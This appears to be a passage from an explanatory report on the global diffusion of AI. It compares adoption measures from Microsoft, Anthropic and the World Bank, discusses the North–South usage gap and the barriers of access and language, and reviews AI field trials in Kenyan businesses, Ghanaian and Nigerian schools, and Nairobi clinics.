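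The method has other weaknesses that matter most in poor countries. Misra and colleagues convert the number of computers per person into a scale, and they give the country with the fewest a value of 10 percent whatever its true figure, because they thought the estimates would otherwise be unrealistically low. Countries with too little data get a regional average, so Mali, Niger and Nigeria all have the same figure. Data are limited for Russia, Iran and part of China. The method would also miss some of the tools the World Bank recommends, because using them doesn't involve visiting a website on a Windows computer. Examples are Nuru, which farmers use to diagnose sick plants, and Ask Viamo Anything, which they can call on a basic phone.

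Even in a rich country, estimates of AI use depend on how it is measured. Microsoft's figure for the United States in the second quarter of 2026 was 33 percent, but in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, a series of national surveys, 60.8 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI in August. In the same surveys, about 40 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but it assisted only 5.3 percent of work hours.

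For Anthropic's simpler index, Appel and colleagues divided each country's share of a million sampled Claude conversations by its share of the working-age population. A score of 1 means that a country's use is proportional to its working-age population. Singapore scored 4.57, the United States 3.62, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Income per person predicts the score fairly well. Countries with 1 percent higher income score about 0.7 percent higher, so a country with a tenth of another's income would be expected to score about a fifth as high.

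The index covers one company's product, which is especially popular with programmers, and Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. France scored only about half as high as the United States, although by Microsoft's measure a much larger share of people use AI in France. But the index does reflect how much people use AI, which Microsoft's figure leaves out. The share of people using AI was about four times as high in Singapore as in India, but Singapore had about 17 times as many Claude conversations per person. Some of that difference reflects who chooses Claude, but it suggests that counting users understates the gap in AI use.

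### A wider gap, but a steady ratio

Microsoft divides the world into a Global North, roughly the richer countries, and a Global South. The table combines first-quarter figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) with the company's second-quarter figures, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in September.

| Share of working-age people using AI | Global North | Global South | Gap | North ÷ South |
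|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

The gap is widening in percentage points, the measure Microsoft uses, but it has hardly changed in relative terms. Over the period in the table, the share of people using AI grew by 26 percent in the North and 24 percent in the South. The world figure for the second quarter was 18.8 percent, which implies that about four-fifths of working-age people and about two-thirds of AI users live in the South.

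The share varies much more widely among individual countries. In the second quarter it was 73.3 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 13.4 percent in Thailand, according to the Thai news service RYT9 (2026). The United States ranks 21st, so the leaders are not simply the richest countries or the ones that build AI.

A gap can widen for years even if poorer countries eventually catch up. Suppose two countries follow the same S-shaped curve toward a ceiling of 90 percent over about twenty years, but one starts five years later. The gap between them is 9 points in the leader's fifth year, 34 points in its tenth and fifteenth, and 9 points again in its twentieth. Someone who saw only the first ten years would conclude that the later country was falling far behind, although it was following the same path five years later.

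The table fits both a delay and a lower ceiling, which the World Bank expects for developing countries, because the two produce the same early pattern. If the South kept gaining 0.8 points a quarter, as it did in the spring of 2026, it would reach the North's present level in about four years, a very short delay by historical standards.

The World Bank's forecast implies that the gap will widen by about 2 points a year until 2035. The gap in Microsoft's data has widened by nearly 3 points in a little over a year, which is roughly in line with the forecast. The two are hard to compare, though, because the World Bank counts only ChatGPT users and starts from a gap more than twice as large as Microsoft's.

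### Access or demand?

Knowing why people in poorer countries use AI less helps forecast how it will spread. If they lack an internet connection, use should rise as networks and cheap phones spread, but building networks will raise use much less if they are already online and still don't use AI.

Microsoft's evidence supports the first explanation. Misra and colleagues examined the 15 countries with the lowest internet access among the 111 for which they had separate estimates. Only 9 percent of working-age people in those 15 countries used AI, compared with 17 percent across all 111. But among people with internet access, 23 percent used it, compared with 20 percent in the other countries. In Zambia, 12 percent of the population used AI, but 34 percent of people online did. In Pakistan, the figures were 10 and 33 percent. Misra and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle in these countries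 is access, not a lack of demand.

The World Bank's figures, which also count only internet users, suggest the opposite. They show people in low-income countries using ChatGPT about one thirty-fifth as much as people in rich ones. About 27 percent of people in low-income countries are online. AI users would therefore be about 6 percent of the population if 23 percent of those online use AI, as in Microsoft's 15 countries, and about 0.2 percent if 0.7 percent do.

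The estimates disagree partly because they count different things. The World Bank's figure covers only ChatGPT, and most of the very poorest countries are missing from Microsoft's 15 because they had too little data. The 10 percent floor on Microsoft's computer scale may also matter. It raises the estimated number of AI users in countries with few computers, and dividing that number by a small online population raises the percentage further. In Burundi, which Misra and colleagues left out of the comparison because it has only a regional average, the calculation implies that 55 percent of people online use AI, which is higher than in Norway and very unlikely.

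People already online in a poor country are more likely than those who will connect later to live in cities, to have finished school and to work in offices, so comparing them with everyone online in a rich country makes AI adoption in the poor country look stronger. Suppose 35 percent of people are online, 23 percent of them use AI, and the online share then doubles. AI use rises from 8 to 16 percent of the population if the newcomers adopt it at the same rate, but only to 12 percent if they adopt it at half that rate. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that newly connected users may adopt more slowly.

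Microsoft's figures for early 2026 allow a rough division of the gap between the whole North and the whole South.

| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Use the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Have basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Use AI | 27.5% | 15.4% |
| AI users as a share of internet users | about 31% | about 23% |
| AI users as a share of people with digital skills | about 39% | about 32% |

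The last two rows come from dividing the AI figure by the figures above it. On this rough calculation, internet access accounts for a little over half of the relative gap, and access and skills together account for about two-thirds. About a third of the gap would remain even if people in the South were as connected and skilled as people in the North.

### Languages with little text

Language probably explains some of that remainder. AI models learn from text, nearly half of the text on the web is in English, and most of the world's 7,000 or so languages barely appear there. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) sorts countries by how much text is available in their main language. In countries where little is available, such as Ethiopia and Cambodia, 9.9 percent of working-age people used AI in 2025, compared with 21.3 percent elsewhere.

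Most of those countries are also poor. After the researchers accounted for income, electricity, internet access and the age of the population, the gap shrank from about 11 points to 2.1. They estimate that the share of people using AI in these countries would rise by about a fifth, from 10 percent to about 12.1 percent, if their main language had more text. Language therefore explains only a small part of the difference.

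The estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.8 points. Few countries with high-resource languages otherwise resemble those with low-resource languages, so the comparison group carries only as much information as about 21 countries would. The classification is also crude because it assigns each country a single main language. It counts Ivory Coast as a country with a low-resource language and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as one with a high-resource language, although French is the official language of both. The researchers found no clear change in the gap from 2024 to 2025.

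Daepp and Slaughter found in 2024 records from Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot that users in Asia and Africa wrote in English far more often than would be expected from the number of English speakers there, especially where models performed poorly in local languages. The early users were therefore disproportionately people who knew English, and in many poor countries those are the better educated.

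The language barrier can fall quickly without government action. On one standard knowledge test, an OpenAI model from early 2023 answered 70 percent of questions correctly in English and 50 percent in Japanese. By 2024 a newer model scored 89 and 80 percent, and on a harder test in 2025, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. The share of people using AI in Japan rose from under 17 percent in the first half of 2025 to 24.7 percent a year later. In South Korea, where ChatGPT use surged after GPT-5 improved its Korean, the share rose from 26 to over 40 percent. Other things also changed in both countries, so better language skills may not explain all of the growth.

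But neither country is a good guide to Malawi, because Japanese and Korean have plenty of text for a model to learn from and Chichewa has very little. Misra, Zamir and colleagues argue that models cannot perform reasonably well in such languages without new collections of text.

### Coding, homework and handing over whole tasks

People in different countries also use AI for different things. In Anthropic's data, programming accounts for more than half of Claude use in India and about a third worldwide. Requests for translation and legal help stand out in Brazil, as do requests for help with cooking, job applications and medical questions in the United States. In countries that use Claude more, people use it for a wider range of purposes, including education, office work and science.

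Appel and colleagues describe this as a matter of maturity, in which use starts with programming and diversifies as adoption grows. This is a small stage theory, and its evidence is a comparison of countries at a single date. India's programming share might fall as more Indians use Claude, or it might stay high because India has a very large software industry, an explanation Appel and colleagues also mention. Only data that follow India over several years could show which is right.

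People in poorer countries seem to use Bing Copilot differently from Claude. Daepp and Slaughter sampled 54,841 regular Copilot users in 227 countries and territories, who had about 687,000 conversations between April and September 2024. They used an AI model to sort the conversations into schooling, paid work, household tasks, personal care and leisure, and checked its choices against those of two people. Schooling was the main purpose for most users in two-thirds of countries. It was more common in poorer countries, while leisure was more common in richer ones. A free chatbot built into a search engine attracts students, while Claude attracts programmers, so data from either product don't represent a whole country's use of AI.

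Heavy use of AI for schoolwork could be good news, since research on the early internet found that less advantaged people spent more of their time online on entertainment. But "schooling" includes any question that looks like an assignment. It covers both students who ask for an explanation of fractions and students who ask for answers to copy, though they probably won't learn the same amount.

How people work with AI also differs between countries. Appel and colleagues separated conversations in which the user hands over a whole task from those in which the user asks for explanations or goes back and forth with Claude. Between late 2024 and August 2025, the share of conversations worldwide in which users handed over tasks with little further discussion rose from 27 to 39 percent. Users in countries with low use were more likely to delegate in this way, even after the researchers adjusted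 for the kinds of task. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that early adopters everywhere may prefer to delegate.

This bears on the argument that countries learn by adopting technology. A junior programmer in Bangalore who asks Claude to explain an error and then fixes it knows more afterward, but may learn little if Claude writes the whole program, even though the client gets the software sooner. Delegation will become more attractive everywhere as AI systems become more reliable, and the 2025 figures are probably already out of date.

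When businesses connect Claude directly to their own software, 77 percent of the use consists of handing over tasks, compared with about half on Claude's website. Appel and colleagues found that price had little effect on what these businesses used Claude for. The cost of getting their own information into a form the model could use seemed to hold some of them back. Cheaper AI may therefore not be enough to bring in a firm that keeps its accounts in paper ledgers. Anthropic does not break this business data down by country.

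### Trials in Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria

Usage figures don't show whether AI helps the people who use it. A few field trials do, and their results are mixed.

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Nicholas Otis and colleagues followed 640 small-business owners in Kenya for five months. They gave a randomly chosen group an AI business adviser on WhatsApp, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and gave the others a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference to revenue and profit. But it improved results by about 15 percent for owners whose businesses were doing well at the start, and worsened them by about 8 percent for those whose businesses were doing badly.

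Stronger and weaker businesses both asked for advice, but the weaker ones asked about harder problems. An owner who wants a better advertisement can use a chatbot's answer at once, while one whose costs exceed sales may need money or a different business. In many experiments in rich countries, AI has helped the least skilled workers most, so a forecaster who applied those results to Kenyan shopkeepers would have expected the weaker businesses to gain most. But those experiments mostly used well-defined tasks, such as writing a letter or answering a customer.

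Results in education have been better. In *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024), Owen Henkel and colleagues tested Rori, a mathematics tutor that pupils message on WhatsApp, with about 1,000 pupils in 11 schools in Ghana. For eight months, pupils in some schools used Rori for two half-hour sessions a week on top of their normal lessons, while the rest had only the normal lessons. The Rori group's scores improved by 0.37 standard deviations more, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 64th.

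The researchers assigned whole schools rather than individual pupils, so the trial provides less information than its number of pupils suggests. Pupils in one school share teachers and a head, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If a tenth of the variation in progress came from differences between schools, 1,000 pupils in 11 schools would provide about as much information as 100 unrelated pupils. With so few schools, one unusually good head teacher could affect the result. The pupils with Rori also had an extra hour of mathematics a week, so some of the gain might have come from the added time rather than the tutor.

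A World Bank team found a smaller gain in Nigeria. For *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), Martín De Simone and colleagues randomly chose secondary school students for a six-week after-school program, in which they practiced English with Microsoft's Copilot while teachers guided them. Their English improved by 0.23 standard deviations more than that of other students. Girls gained more than boys, and here too students who had started with better grades gained more than the rest.

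The largest test was in health care, at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Penda added a tool to its record system that warns clinicians when a diagnosis or treatment looks wrong. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Robert Korom and colleagues, compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Some of the researchers worked at OpenAI, whose model the tool used. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ clearly between the groups. Korom and colleagues stressed that the benefit depended on active efforts to get clinicians to use the tool.

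### Why a pilot does not forecast a national result

Each of these trials shows what a tool did for particular people while somebody made sure they used it. A national forecast needs several other numbers. Suppose a government wants to offer Rori to every school and forecasts the pilot's gain of 0.37 standard deviations. If 40 percent of schools have enough phones and a signal, half of those keep up two sessions a week, and the gain is half as large without the researchers' supervision, the national gain is 0.37 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.04 standard deviations. Only the first of these four numbers comes from the pilot. The other three depend on complements such as electricity, connectivity, skills and management, which the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* describes as weak in many countries.

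The organization that runs a program can matter as much as the program. In Kenya, before AI, a charity had raised test scores by hiring extra teachers on short contracts, and the government planned to do the same nationwide. Tessa Bold and colleagues randomly assigned some schools to a version run by the charity World Vision and others to one run by the education ministry. Scores rose in World Vision's schools but not in the ministry's, although both used the same design. Schools in the Ghanaian trial belonged to a private network that had reason to make Rori work, and a ministry with thousands of schools may have neither the staff nor the motive to do the same.

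Benefits to individuals can also cancel out. If an AI adviser helps one shop in a Nairobi street attract more customers, some of them will come from the shop next door. A trial comparing the two shops would count the whole difference as a gain, although the street's total sales would hardly rise. If every shop had the adviser, the gain would be smaller still. Better diagnosis and arithmetic are less likely to cancel out, because treating one patient correctly doesn't make another sicker, unless the clinic runs out of medicine.

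Pilots can also make a technology look worse than it will be. The Kenyan business trial used GPT-4, and AI systems have become far more capable since. A newer AI adviser might detect when it can't usefully answer a struggling owner's question, or might work through the shop's accounts before giving advice. Better models would increase the gains for people who use them well, but they would not put more phones in schools. Forecasters who adjust a pilot's results for better models therefore also need current figures for access and use, which for most low-income countries are still regional averages.
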